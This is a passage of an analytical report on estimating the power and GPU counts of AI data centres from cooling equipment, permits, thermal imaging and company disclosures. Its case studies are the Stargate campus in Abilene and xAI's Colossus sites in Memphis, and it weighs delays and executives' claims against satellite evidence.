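The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. The overhead in the second formula covers CPUs, memory, networking and other hardware, and is about 1.74 for a GB200 rack. If an analyst infers 100 megawatts of IT power from the cooling equipment and each chip draws 1.2 kilowatts, the building can support about 48,000 chips with that overhead. The analyst can then convert this count to H100-equivalents.

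A Google building in Omaha is a good test of the model. It has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, from which the model predicts 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The towers' water flow, given in a permit, implies just under 212 megawatts.

Epoch AI does not expect all its estimates to be this close. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on settings such as fan speed, but Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. The two estimates it could compare with a known cooling capacity were nearly perfect. For estimates it could compare with another reference point, such as a chip count, it first reported differences of a factor of 1.5 or less. It later reported that the estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values.

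Those newer figures probably overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned it partly on the same reference data. Epoch AI also found that 80 percent of IT power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is a safer guide. For an estimate of 206 megawatts, the IT power of two Abilene buildings, that range is 147 to 288 megawatts, or between one and a half and almost three buildings. At Abilene, an analyst can count buildings and use Crusoe's figure for each, but many sites have no such disclosure.

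Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause much larger errors. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The equipment was actually air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet a single building can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

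A good power estimate can produce a bad GPU estimate if the chip type is wrong. When nobody has disclosed the chips, Epoch AI infers them from what the owner has been buying and assumes three months between sale and installation. *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI's log of changes to its database, records one large correction. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while the estimated power barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts. It had replaced most of the Ascend 910C chips in its estimate with a mix of other models.

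### Power equipment, permits and meters

An analyst can get a second estimate of a site's size from its substations, especially if the capacity of a similar substation is known. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the local utility published a map with the capacities of two substations, 8 and 150 megawatts. A third was about as big as the larger one, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts, which matched the utility's figure for the additional supply.

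Air-quality permits are useful because they list the number and size of a site's diesel backup generators. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, although Epoch AI warns that the largest sites increasingly install less backup capacity. Applications for gas turbines may also include blueprints and the planned number of buildings. But permits show what a company has asked to do, which may differ from what it has built. Aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 turbines at Colossus, where the available permits had covered 15.

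Building filings often give completion dates, but these can refer to different stages, so an analyst needs to know which work a filing covers before using its date in a forecast. For Vantage's campus in Shackelford County, Epoch AI takes the construction completion date from the Texas filing and adds six months for installation and commissioning. For Building 2 at Abilene it added nothing, presumably because that filing covered the fit-out of the data halls and the date agreed with the images. However, Building 4 was not fully running on 24 March 2026, after its filed date had passed.

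Metered electricity use would be better evidence, but it is rarely public for a single site, though grid operators publish some totals. By June 2026, ERCOT (2026), which runs most of the Texas grid, had approved 8,926 megawatts of large loads to energise. Those loads' peak use that month was 3,966 megawatts, or 44 percent of the approved amount. ERCOT adds up each customer's own monthly peak, so customers peaking at different times does not explain the gap.

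ERCOT also has a measure that counts more capacity as running, because it uses each customer's highest demand to date. On that basis, ERCOT counted 5.9 gigawatts as running in April and another 3.2 gigawatts as approved but not operational, so about 65 percent of approved capacity was running. Both measures cover large customers of all kinds, and neither shows whether a particular building is running. A low reading wouldn't prove that GPUs were missing, since average use at data centres is well below capacity. But the totals do show that permission to energise is weak evidence that a load is running.

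### Signs that a building is running

Heat is the most direct sign an outsider can detect. In *Vulcan Weekly Research* (December 2025), SynMax describes flying a thermal drone over Abilene. The heat exchangers at the first two buildings were warm, and SynMax concluded that both buildings were fully operational, because the exchangers stay cold when a building has power but its GPUs are idle or absent. The images are strong evidence that GPUs were running, but weaker evidence that both buildings were fully operational. SynMax reported which exchangers were warm but didn't measure how much heat they released, and a partly filled building might warm them too.

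The drone flight also came too late to show when the buildings had started operating. SynMax cites two start dates, 31 July 2025 from the data company Industrial Information Resources and 30 September from Crusoe. Epoch AI dates Building 2's start to 24 December, because an image from 26 September still showed trucks and construction equipment there. The earliest and latest dates for that building are almost five months apart. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, since some companies count a site as operational once it draws power and others wait until the computing clusters are online.

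Satellites can also detect heat. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises images with 3.5-metre pixels that can show a site starting up days or weeks before any public announcement. This seems plausible for a large campus, but SatVu sells the images, its example is a bitcoin mine, and it lists no start dates that it identified correctly.

Pollution may also show whether a site's own gas plant is running. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, used a NASA satellite instrument to study the plant that powers xAI's Colossus 2. They averaged the images over two-week periods, rotated them to align the wind direction, and subtracted the pollution from before the turbines arrived. They first detected a plume in December 2025. Emissions then lagged behind the number of installed turbines, which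 suggests that only some of the turbines were running.

Estimating from the plume how many megawatts are running is harder. Gauld and colleagues calculated the plant's emissions per kilowatt-hour from its installed capacity, so using that rate to estimate running capacity would be circular. The method also works only when the turbines emit heavily. Emissions averaged 870 kilograms an hour after February 2026, but the 47 kilograms an hour expected under the plant's permit would have been undetectable.

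### How Epoch AI corrected its figures

On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI reported that Abilene was operating at 0.6 gigawatts of facility power, with four of its eight buildings running. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational there, which meant two buildings at 103 megawatts of IT power each. Epoch AI's *Changelog* dates the correction to the same day. By 23 April the report gave 0.3 gigawatts, but Epoch AI missed one sentence that still counts four buildings as operational.

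There were already signs that the first figure was too high. In a March post covered by Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports*, Oracle described two buildings as completely operational. In an image from 24 March, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete but had fewer cars parked beside them than the first two, which suggested that they were still ramping up. Epoch AI had nevertheless listed them as operational from 1 April. It later moved that date to late May, and the date for the last two buildings from July to November.

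A building that looks finished may be months from delivery. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete two months before Epoch AI's revised start date, and that date may be early. An analyst should record a finished-looking building as capacity due soon, and wait for evidence of heat, power use or delivered chips before counting it as running.

Oracle's results allow a rough check on the revised date. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* reports that Oracle delivered 131,000 GPUs at Abilene from June to August 2026, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter. That implies about 69,000 in the previous quarter and 200,000 over the two quarters, very close to the 201,600 that Epoch AI attributes to Buildings 3 to 6. But filling Buildings 3 and 4 takes about 100,000 GPUs, so they were probably only about two-thirds full at the end of May, assuming none of the 69,000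 went to other buildings.

Trackers' estimates can also be too low. Epoch AI raised its figure for Abilene from 421 to 618 megawatts on 28 October, nearly seven weeks after Oracle told investors that it had delivered six buildings.

Epoch AI's current figure of 824 megawatts for all eight buildings is an extrapolation. Epoch AI thought Building 8 looked roughly the same in March 2026 as Building 3 had the previous September, and assumed it would also need seven months to start operating. The seven months are based on the old April date for Building 3. With the revised date in late May, the same reasoning implies that Building 8 will start operating in mid-November, about two weeks later than the date in the database.

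Epoch AI's correction for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio came from a mistake of a different kind, about what was inside the buildings, which better images would not have shown. On 10 April 2026, it cut its estimate of the site's final capacity from 1.2 to 1.0 million H100-equivalents. An industry expert familiar with the project had told Epoch AI that the five older data centres it was counting were not the ones Meta had refitted with 129,000 H100s, and that the first tent building was not for AI.

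### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks evidence for the claim that a certain number of GPUs are working now, from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner or user reports GPUs or power delivered, and images agree | Number of working GPUs | "Delivered" can have a loose meaning |
| Metered power use, or heat from the cooling equipment | Some GPUs are running | Rarely public, and a poor guide to how many |
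| Recent images with all cooling and power equipment in place | The building could start soon | Delivery may be months away |
| Power estimate from cooling equipment | Largest number of GPUs the site could run | Often wrong by tens of percent, and chip type may be unknown |
| Permits and building filings | Planned size and likely dates | Plans change, and dates refer to different stages |
| Builder's press release about a milestone | Construction is probably under way | Terms are vague and claims can be early |
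| Announced capacity and opening date | The company's intention | There may be no land, permits or power |

A chip owner's report ranks above a thermal image because it gives a quantity and executives who mislead investors risk legal trouble. The report would rank lower without images that support it, because companies such as Oracle have an interest in reporting fast progress.

Agreement between sources is much weaker evidence if one relies on the other. Ten news stories that repeat Crusoe's figure for GPUs per building count as one source. The same problem can arise within a single tracker's data. Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips xAI owns comes from its analysis of xAI's data centres, so it cannot be used to check that analysis.

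## Stargate in Abilene: the planned phases and what was installed

In March 2025, Bloomberg reported how many chips OpenAI and Oracle planned to install in Abilene, and Crusoe announced when it expected to finish the buildings. The campus now has far more chips than planned, but construction has fallen months behind schedule.

| | Chip plan, reported by Bloomberg | Construction plan, announced by Crusoe |
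|---|---|---|
| Early target | 16,000 GB200s by the end of summer 2025 | 2 buildings with over 200 MW, energised in the first half of 2025 |
| Full target | 64,000 GB200s by the end of 2026 | 6 more buildings by mid-2026, for 1.2 GW in total |
| Source | One unnamed person | Company press release |

*OpenAI, Oracle Eye Nvidia Chips for Stargate* (2025), a Bloomberg story reprinted in Financial Express, attributes both chip figures to one person who discussed internal plans anonymously. That person also said the chips would go into "several halls" in phases.

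The plan for 64,000 GB200s was smaller than the plan for the full campus, which would hold about 400,000 GPUs at Crusoe's figure of up to 50,000 per building. The GB200s would fill 16 percent of that capacity if each is one GPU, or 32 percent if each is a two-GPU superchip.

### What arrived, and when

Oracle began installing racks in June 2025. By July OpenAI had started using the active parts of the site, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Oracle ink deal to build massive Stargate data center*. In a fact sheet of 23 September, Oracle (2025) described one building as up and running and seven as still under construction. A week later Crusoe announced that the two-building first phase was "live". Epoch AI's estimate is closer to Oracle's account, with Building 1 fully operational around 26 September and Building 2 on 24 December.

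On its December 2025 earnings call, Oracle said it had delivered more than 96,000 GB200s at Abilene. Two buildings hold about 100,000 GPUs, so Oracle was almost certainly counting individual GPUs, not superchips. Converge Digest's *Oracle delivers big AI numbers but with escalating capex and guidance pressure* also calls them GPUs.

The count then barely moved for almost three months. Oracle's *From the Q4 earnings call*, a post about its June 2026 results, put delivery at 42 percent of the campus, or about 168,000 GPUs, with about 69,000 of those delivered between March and May. That leaves about 99,000 at the end of February, about 3,000 more than in December. Rounding in the published figures could raise the increase to about 8,000, but not much further.

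The likely reason is that the first two buildings were full and no others were ready. In mid-January, Building 3 still showed signs of construction, and Buildings 5 to 8 had few or no chillers. Oracle does not seem to have been short of equipment in general, since Oracle (2026) reported handing over more than 400 megawatts to customers from December to February. At most about 16 of those megawatts can have been at Abilene.

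Deliveries resumed in the spring. Epoch AI estimates that Buildings 3 and 4 were operational by 23 May, which would put half the campus in use. The date is a rough inference, but it would match the 16 months Building 1 took from land clearing to operation. Oracle's figure of 42 percent, from almost three weeks later, suggests that the buildings were still being filled.

On 10 September 2026, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, or 75 percent of the total. It had installed 131,000 GPUs there from June to August, according to Constellation Research. If those GPUs raised the share delivered from 42 to 75 percent, the whole campus would hold about 397,000, close to the 400,000 expected from eight buildings of 50,000 each.

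Oracle said on the same call that OpenAI had trained its GPT-6 Astra model at Abilene. OpenAI had already released the model by then, so much of the training probably took place when the campus had somewhere between 100,000 and 200,000 GPUs, well short of its final size.

Nobody has confirmed that the last two buildings are finished. Epoch AI estimates that they started operating around 1 November, but Oracle described the campus as only "nearly complete" in a statement that EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026) dates to 20 November. Some of the GPUs were probably still missing, because Oracle was defending its ability to fulfil the OpenAI contract and had good reason to announce a finished campus. The phrase could also refer to minor building work. Company statements so far support at most 618 megawatts and about 300,000 GPUs.

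### The chip plan, exceeded early

The 300,000 GPUs in the first six buildings are 4.7 times the planned number if "64,000 GB200" meant single GPUs, and 2.3 times if it meant superchips.

The site also passed the target early. Under the smaller reading of the target, it did so between late September and December 2025, at least a year before the deadline. Under the larger reading, which required 128,000 GPUs, it reached the target between March and early June 2026, more than six months before the deadline.

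This result is reversed only on a very literal reading that counts GB200s alone. Epoch AI believes that the campus uses both B200 and B300 chips, and the GB200 contains only the B200. If only the first two buildings have GB200s, the site has about 50,000 GB200 superchips, fewer than 64,000. The other chips are newer and at least as fast, so it would be odd to call this a shortfall, but someone settling a bet on the exact wording might have to consider it. A forecast question should therefore count later chips of the same family.

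It is harder to tell whether the site met the early target of 16,000 by the end of summer 2025, because no company published a count at the time. If Building 1 filled at a steady rate from late June to 26 September, it had about 35,000 GPUs by the end of August, enough to meet the target whether it meant 16,000 or 32,000 GPUs. But installation may have started slowly. In that case, it is doubtful that the building had 32,000 GPUs by the end of August, though it probably did by 22 September.

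### How late the buildings were

The project looks worse when judged by its construction dates. The table uses June 30 as the deadline in both years and shows how long after that date each building became fully operational.

| Buildings | Due | Fully operational | Slip | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2025 | 26 September 2025 | 3 months | Estimate, supported by Oracle's fact sheet |
| 2 | June 2025 | 24 December 2025 | 6 months | Estimate, supported by Oracle's chip count |
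| 3 and 4 | June 2026 | 23 May to early July 2026 | About none | Estimates |
| 5 and 6 | June 2026 | By 10 September 2026 | Up to 2.4 months | Company statement |
| 7 and 8 | June 2026 | Probably after 20 November 2026 | Probably over 4.7 months | Oracle's "nearly complete" |

The early July date for Buildings 3 and 4 assumes that Oracle filled the campus one pair of buildings at a time. At the rate of 131,000 GPUs in three months, Oracle would have needed about 22 days from 10 June to install the last 32,000 in those two buildings.

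If the last two buildings were still unfinished on 20 November, the first phase slipped by six months and the second by at least 4.7. The average delay per building was shorter, roughly two and a half to three months, because Buildings 3 and 4 were on time. The average delay is more useful for forecasting how much computing OpenAI had over the year, but when it could use the whole campus at once depends more on the last building's completion date.

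The delays are long compared with the planned construction times. Crusoe began work on the first two buildings in June 2024 and planned to finish them in about 13 months, but they took about 19. It planned a little over 15 months for the other six, which have taken at least 20. Both phases were still quick for projects of this size, and the schedule left little room for problems.

In mid-2026, when all eight buildings were due, about half the IT power was ready. Epoch AI estimates 412 of 824 megawatts. Oracle's figures of 42 percent on 10 June and 75 percent three months later imply a similar share, about 49 percent at the end of June. The true number of working GPUs was close to 200,000. A forecaster who had taken Crusoe's schedule to mean 400,000 by then would have been too high by a factor of two, and one who had interpolated the chip plan would have expected only 46,000 single GPUs, or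 92,000 on the larger reading.

Crusoe promised that the first two buildings would be "energised", meaning they would have power, by June 2025, not that their GPUs would be working. By that measure, the first phase slipped by zero to three months, compared with six months for a user waiting for all the GPUs. Building 1 probably had power on time. According to Oracle, OpenAI's work there went live less than a year after construction began, which is possible only if part of the building had power by about June. Building 2 had power by the end of September, if Crusoe's announcement was accurate.

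In March 2025, Crusoe expected to complete construction of the six later buildings in mid-2026. Two months later, in an announcement about the project's funding, Crusoe (2025) said it expected to energise them in mid-2026. The actual completion and energisation dates are not public. Epoch AI judged from a satellite image of late July 2026 that Buildings 5 to 8 had their structures and roofs but were still being fitted out, and that the campus's large substation looked complete. Crusoe may therefore have met the energising target for several buildings, or even for all six. Only Buildings 5 and 6 have a firm latest possible date for energisation, because they must have had power before Oracle delivered them.

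The companies' claims to be on schedule need the same care. On 10 March 2026 Oracle posted that Abilene "remains on schedule" and that any claim of delay was inaccurate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*, which still gave mid-2026 as the completion date. Two weeks later, a satellite image showed no chillers at Building 6. Building 3 had some of its chillers in September 2025 and still needed about eight months to become operational, so Building 6 had little chance of working by the end of June.

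The date had changed by 27 March, when Crusoe announced its next Abilene project. Converge Digest reported then that the existing campus was "on track" to reach 1.2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, up to six months later than the original date. Oracle may have meant the schedule in its contract with OpenAI, which is not public and could have had later dates from the start. Oracle also reported that, across the company, it had delivered 90 percent of its committed capacity on or ahead of schedule from December to February, but it didn't publish that schedule either, and hardly any of the capacity was at Abilene.

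Oracle's short-range forecast was much more accurate. In June 2026 it expected to deliver another 35 percent of the campus within 90 days and the rest in the following quarter, according to Converge Digest's *Oracle’s AI Infrastructure Business Drives 93% IaaS Growth*. It delivered 33 percent in 92 days. By June the buildings had roofs and the racks were presumably on order, so little could still go badly wrong. The remaining quarter of the campus was due by about the end of November, and "nearly complete" on 20 November fits either an on-time finish or a short delay.

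### Why the chip plan was so low

The simplest explanation is that Bloomberg's source was describing only part of the site. A hall at Abilene holds about 12,500 GPUs, so 64,000 would fill about five of the campus's 32 halls, or ten if the source meant superchips. The phrase "several halls" fits five better than ten, and neither number suggests a plan for the whole campus. When the source spoke to Bloomberg, Crusoe had not yet announced that it was starting work on the six later buildings.

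The deadline fits less well with a plan that covered only the first two buildings. They were due to have power by mid-2025, so Oracle would have been allowing itself another 18 months to fill two thirds of them. It actually filled them almost completely within six months. Perhaps Oracle expected chips to be scarce, or perhaps the source passed on a cautious internal schedule.

The other explanation is that the order grew. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle was buying about 400,000 GB200s for Abilene for $40 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Oracle reported to buy 400,000 Nvidia chips for first Stargate data center*, 2025). That is more than six times the number Bloomberg had reported eleven weeks earlier, and it exactly matches the capacity of the eight buildings if each GB200 is one GPU.

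The reported price, however, suggests that the 400,000 figure counts superchips rather than individual GPUs. Forty billion dollars for 400,000 GPUs is $100,000 each, while Epoch AI's cost figures for the campus imply only about $52,000. At that lower price, $40 billion would buy almost 800,000 GPUs, or about 400,000 superchips, and SiliconANGLE describes each GB200 as two GPUs with a CPU. But Abilene has room for only half that many GPUs. Either the reported price was too high, it included other equipment, or some of the chips were meant for other sites.

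These explanations are compatible. The title of Crusoe's original announcement, listed in Lockwood's notes, shows that it planned from the start to expand to 1.2 gigawatts. Oracle probably committed to filling more of the campus in the spring of 2025, while the possible size of the campus stayed the same. In that case, 64,000 may have been roughly the firm plan for the early halls in March, with Oracle adding the rest once the six later buildings were going ahead. None of the companies has published the original chip schedule, so this remains a guess.

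Faster installation can explain only part of the excess. Oracle said in March 2026 that it had quadrupled its output of racks within a year and cut the time from a rack's delivery to its first revenue by 60 percent in several months. This helps explain how it installed 131,000 GPUs in one summer, but not why the buildings had room for six times as many GPUs as the plan mentioned.

### The expansion that changed tenant

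In September 2025 Oracle and OpenAI announced a further 600 megawatts near the Abilene campus. Oracle's fact sheet called this expansion "potential" but counted it in the more than 5.5 gigawatts that Abilene, the expansion and three new sites could together deliver. Readers could easily have missed that about a tenth of this total had no signed lease.

On 6 March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped the expansion. Press reports gave several reasons, which Tom's Hardware collected:

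- Talks about financing had failed.
- Winter weather had disrupted the liquid cooling and taken several buildings offline for days.
- Power for the expansion was about a year away, which The Information called the "real reason". By then Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, would be available.

Sachin Katti, the OpenAI executive in charge of expanding its computing, said the company had considered expanding Abilene further but chose to put the capacity elsewhere.

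Oracle replied on 9 March, calling the reports "false and incorrect". It said that it and Crusoe were "operating in lockstep" and that it had completed the leasing for its wider 4.5-gigawatt agreement with OpenAI, but it did not say whether the expansion lease had been dropped. Bloomberg's Ed Ludlow then repeated that the companies were not going ahead with that lease, but agreed that the wider agreement was on track. Both could be right, because Oracle was describing the wider agreement and Bloomberg was describing one part of it. Shareholders were suing Oracle over what it had disclosed about the buildout, which gave it a reason to choose its words carefully.

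OpenAI and Oracle could have ordered Rubin chips for a building due in 2027, unless their terms prevented it. This weakens the Tom's Hardware argument that OpenAI would have been paying for Blackwell chips that were out of date before the buildings opened. A year's wait for power is a better reason to withdraw, if another site could be ready sooner. The current schedule supports The Information's report of that wait, since Crusoe expects to energise the expansion's first building in mid-2027, about 15 months after OpenAI withdrew. It is not known how much the financing mattered.

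Bloomberg reported that Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to secure the space and approached Meta about leasing it, to keep out chips from Nvidia's rival AMD. Nobody confirmed a deal with Meta. On 27 March, three weeks after the first report, Crusoe announced a 900-megawatt campus beside the existing one for Microsoft. A Bloomberg headline cited by Lockwood describes Microsoft as renting the Texas data centre that OpenAI and Oracle had dropped.

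The 600- and 900-megawatt figures may differ mostly because the first counts IT power and the second facility power. Microsoft's campus will have two buildings with up to 336 megawatts of IT power each, or 672 megawatts together, and a 900-megawatt power plant on the site. Oracle's fact sheet doesn't specify whether the original 600 megawatts was IT power or facility power. The project grew by about an eighth if it was IT power, and by half if it was facility power.

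Whether this capacity counts as lost depends on whose computing the forecast covers. A forecast of OpenAI's GPUs at Abilene should remove all of it. A forecast of OpenAI's total should remove it only if no other site replaces it, and the 4.5-gigawatt agreement suggests OpenAI intended to replace it. For the industry, the capacity moved from one AI company to another and may have grown. An analyst adding up announcements has to delete the old 600 megawatts before adding Microsoft's 900 to avoid counting the same project twice.

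The change of tenant may still have caused a delay, but Oracle and OpenAI never published a date for the expansion, so there is no original deadline to measure it against. Microsoft's 900 megawatts are still only planned. Crusoe had begun preparing the site by March 2026, and it will need time to fill the first building with GPUs after energising it. If that takes as long as it did for Building 2, it could last until the end of 2027.

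Abilene's expansion quickly found a new tenant, but it had advantages that many abandoned projects lack. Crusoe already had crews next door, a power plan and a record of finishing buildings there, and demand for computing was high. A project that loses its tenant before it has land or power may never be built. In a record of past projects, it makes sense to list the Abilene expansion twice, once as a cancellation for OpenAI, after the announcement but before a lease was signed, and once as a transfer for the industry that has not yet been delivered.

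## Colossus in Memphis: fast construction and early claims

Elon Musk's AI company xAI built its two Colossus sites in and around Memphis, Tennessee, faster than Crusoe built Abilene. Musk also described the second site as far larger than it was at the time. His rocket company, SpaceX, took over xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public that June. The share sale required SpaceX to publish an account of the construction, which outsiders can compare with satellite images.

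### What the day counts measure

SpaceX gives the official account in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of its share prospectus filed on 1 June. The table lists the prospectus figures alongside dates from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* and *Colossus 2*, two running records based largely on satellite images.

| Cluster | GPUs | Power | Days, per SpaceX | Running, per Epoch AI |
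|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first | 100,000 H100 | 130 MW | 122 | 2 September 2024 |
| Colossus 2, first | 110,000 GB200 | 210 MW | 91 | By 19 October 2025 |
| Colossus 2, second | 110,000 GB300 | 220 MW | 64 | By 6 April 2026 |
| Colossus 2, third | At least 220,000 GB300 | Over 400 MW | Not given | By 15 June 2026 |

"GB200" must mean a single GPU here, because 210 megawatts for 110,000 of them is 1.9 kilowatts each, close to the server power per GPU at Abilene.

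SpaceX says it "brought online" each cluster in a given number of days, but does not say when the count starts or how many GPUs had to be working when it ended. For Colossus 1, the 122-day count seems to cover the whole conversion of the building. Epoch AI dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024, when a new road appeared on the site. Counting 122 days from then gives 24 August, nine days before Epoch's date for the full 100,000 GPUs.

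The counts for Colossus 2 must start much later in the process. Crews began clearing land there on 28 February 2025. A 91-day count from that date would end on 30 May, but the gas turbines were still not fully connected in September. Counting back 91 days from 19 October puts the start around 20 July, almost five months after the clearing began. The 64-day count for the second cluster probably also leaves out much of the building work, since a large array of coolers was almost complete by 13 January and Epoch AI does not show the cluster running until April. Both counts may cover little more than installing the servers.

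SpaceX compares its build times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre on undeveloped land, which is unfair because the benchmark includes work that SpaceX's figures leave out. The first 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 took just under eight months from land clearing, and all 440,000 took less than 16. Abilene's first building took about 16 months for 50,000. Colossus 2 was still very fast, although it had the advantage of a building already on the site.

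### Existing buildings and temporary equipment

xAI avoided most of the slow steps in a normal project. Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux factory, so there was no shell to build. For power, the company relied on its own gas turbines and large batteries, which meant that it didn't have to wait for a full grid connection.

xAI also added equipment in small steps. Each cluster needed only enough power and cooling for its own GPUs. In September 2025, Colossus 2 had 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts, and the batteries were already connected. By January it had more chillers, batteries and turbines, and the first array of large fans was nearly ready. By June the site had enough cooling for about 850 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI, and crews had put half the roof on a third building.

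Replacing temporary equipment can take GPUs out of service. At Colossus 1, workers removed some of the chillers in September 2025 while large cooling towers were being installed. Epoch AI cut its estimate of the site's capacity from 276,000 to 209,000 H100-equivalents, and restored it in November, when a third substation was expected to be supplying power. The site's capacity seems to have fallen by about a quarter for seven weeks, whereas forecasts usually assume that capacity only goes up.

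The turbines have caused the most conflict. xAI had already run more of them at Colossus 1 than its permits covered. For Colossus 2, it put turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's Colossus 2 data center installed 59 natural gas turbines*, relays a report that xAI installed 59 without permission and that about half of them emit 2,500 tons of nitrogen oxides and 22 tons of formaldehyde a year. The nitrogen oxide figure is plausible, since Gauld and colleagues found 870 kilograms an hour in their satellite study of the same plant, which would come to about 7,600 tonnes over a year.

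Mississippi's environmental regulator has since upheld its own permits for a permanent power plant in Southaven after a two-day hearing, according to The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits*. The dispute doesn't seem to have delayed the GPUs so far, and most of the harm has fallen on people who live near the turbines. But a court or regulator could idle working GPUs by ordering the turbines off, a risk that a site with a full grid connection doesn't have.

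That risk may be shrinking. On 29 November 2026, Musk posted that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the regional power utility, was connecting Colossus 2 to a high-voltage line that would supply almost another gigawatt. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) notes that TVA had given no amount or date, and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 megawatts. Two days later, Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported that the connection was live and added nearly a gigawatt of demand. If that figure came from Musk's post, the article does not independently confirm it. The line may be able to carry a gigawatt long before TVA agrees to supply that much or the site draws it.

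### The gigawatt claim of January 2026

In January 2026, Musk said that Colossus 2 was operating as a one-gigawatt cluster and would reach 1.5 gigawatts in April. Satellite images that Epoch AI examined at the time showed about 350 megawatts of cooling. Its later record lists 239 megawatts of IT power for January, so Musk's claim was 4.2 times the actual figure. The April figure was 490 megawatts, about a third of what he had predicted.

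Companies can describe the same site with several power figures, so it is worth checking whether he was simply using a different one.

| Measure, January 2026 | Megawatts | Musk's figure was too high by |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the GPU servers | 210 | 4.8 times |
| IT power | 239 | 4.2 times |
| Facility power, at 1.4 times IT power | 335 | 3.0 times |
| Cooling visible in images | 350 | 2.9 times |
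| IT power of Colossus 1 and 2 together | 579 | 1.7 times |
| Facility power of Colossus 1 and 2 together | 811 | 1.2 times |

No measure of Colossus 2 alone comes close to a gigawatt. Facility power would reach that level only if cooling and losses used three times as much power as the computing equipment, and at a modern site they use less than half as much as that equipment. The last row comes close only because it includes a second site, which Musk wasn't talking about. Even if the second cluster's GPUs had already been working in January, which the cooling could hardly have supported, IT power would have been 490 megawatts.

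The likeliest explanation is that Musk gave the size the cluster was being built to reach as if it were already running.

SpaceX's own figures show roughly when Colossus 2 reached a given capacity. The company reports "Nameplate Compute Draw", which it defines as the number of GPUs installed multiplied by their "all-in" power draw. The measure excludes cooling and does not show whether the GPUs are in use. It was 400 megawatts in the second quarter of 2025, when Colossus 1 was the only site running, according to Bavto (2026). Subtracting that amount from later company totals gives a rough figure for Colossus 2.

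| Date | SpaceX total | Colossus 2, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 | 1.0 GW | 0.6 GW |
| 30 June 2026 | 1.4 GW | 1.0 GW |
| 30 September 2026 | 1.7 GW | 1.3 GW |

By this measure, Colossus 2 reached one gigawatt around the end of June, more than five months after Musk said it had. Epoch AI's estimate of 946 megawatts of IT power in mid-June agrees well with that.

The 1.5 gigawatts promised for April had not arrived by the end of September, a delay of at least five months. SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, expected the company's total to approach 2 gigawatts by the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). That would put Colossus 2 at about 1.6 gigawatts and the delay at around six months. Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 will reach 1.5 gigawatts in late February 2027, but it last updated its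 record in August, before SpaceX reported its September total, and that date now looks too late.

### Which statements were reliable

The expansion described in the June filing went much better. SpaceX expected at least 220,000 more GB300s and over 400 megawatts, and Epoch AI judged that this had been "achieved in time", with the GPUs in place by 15 June.

That judgement is less independent than it looks. The filing's three power figures for Colossus 2 add up to 830 megawatts, and multiplying by 1.14, Epoch AI's usual allowance for other IT equipment, gives Epoch AI's estimate of 946 megawatts. The outside evidence is two checks on how much power the site could support, about 850 megawatts based on its cooling and 900 based on its power plant. Both are slightly below 946, but close enough to make the expansion believable.

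It is also unclear what "in time" means, because SpaceX set no date when it described the expansion. The closest thing to a deadline is the schedule in its contract with the AI developer Anthropic, under which capacity was to ramp up in May and June. SpaceX's reported total rose by 0.4 gigawatts between the end of March and the end of June. That increase matches the planned expansion and suggests that SpaceX met the deadline or nearly did.

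| Statement | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s in 122 days | Filing, about the past | Fits the images |
| 110,000 GB200s in 91 days | Filing, about the past | GPU count fits, start of the count unclear |
| At least 220,000 more GB300s | Filing, about the next phase | Apparently in place by mid-June |
| Colossus 2 is a 1 GW cluster | Musk, January 2026 | Over five months early |
| Colossus 2 will reach 1.5 GW in April | Musk, January 2026 | At least five months late |

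In this small sample, the filing's GPU counts held up, but Musk's round gigawatt figures did not. The legal risk of misleading investors is one reason to expect this. Companies also revise a prospectus heavily before publishing it, whereas a social media post does not go through that process. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft put the cost of the first two Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt. The published version describes the costs only as "considerably lower than industry benchmarks", and nobody has explained the deletion.

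The filing still contains flattering claims, such as that SpaceX was the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". SpaceX needed both Colossus sites to reach 1.0 gigawatt at the end of March, and Amazon's single campus in Indiana passed a gigawatt that same month. Forecasters can use the GPU counts from such a document but should treat claimed records with more caution.

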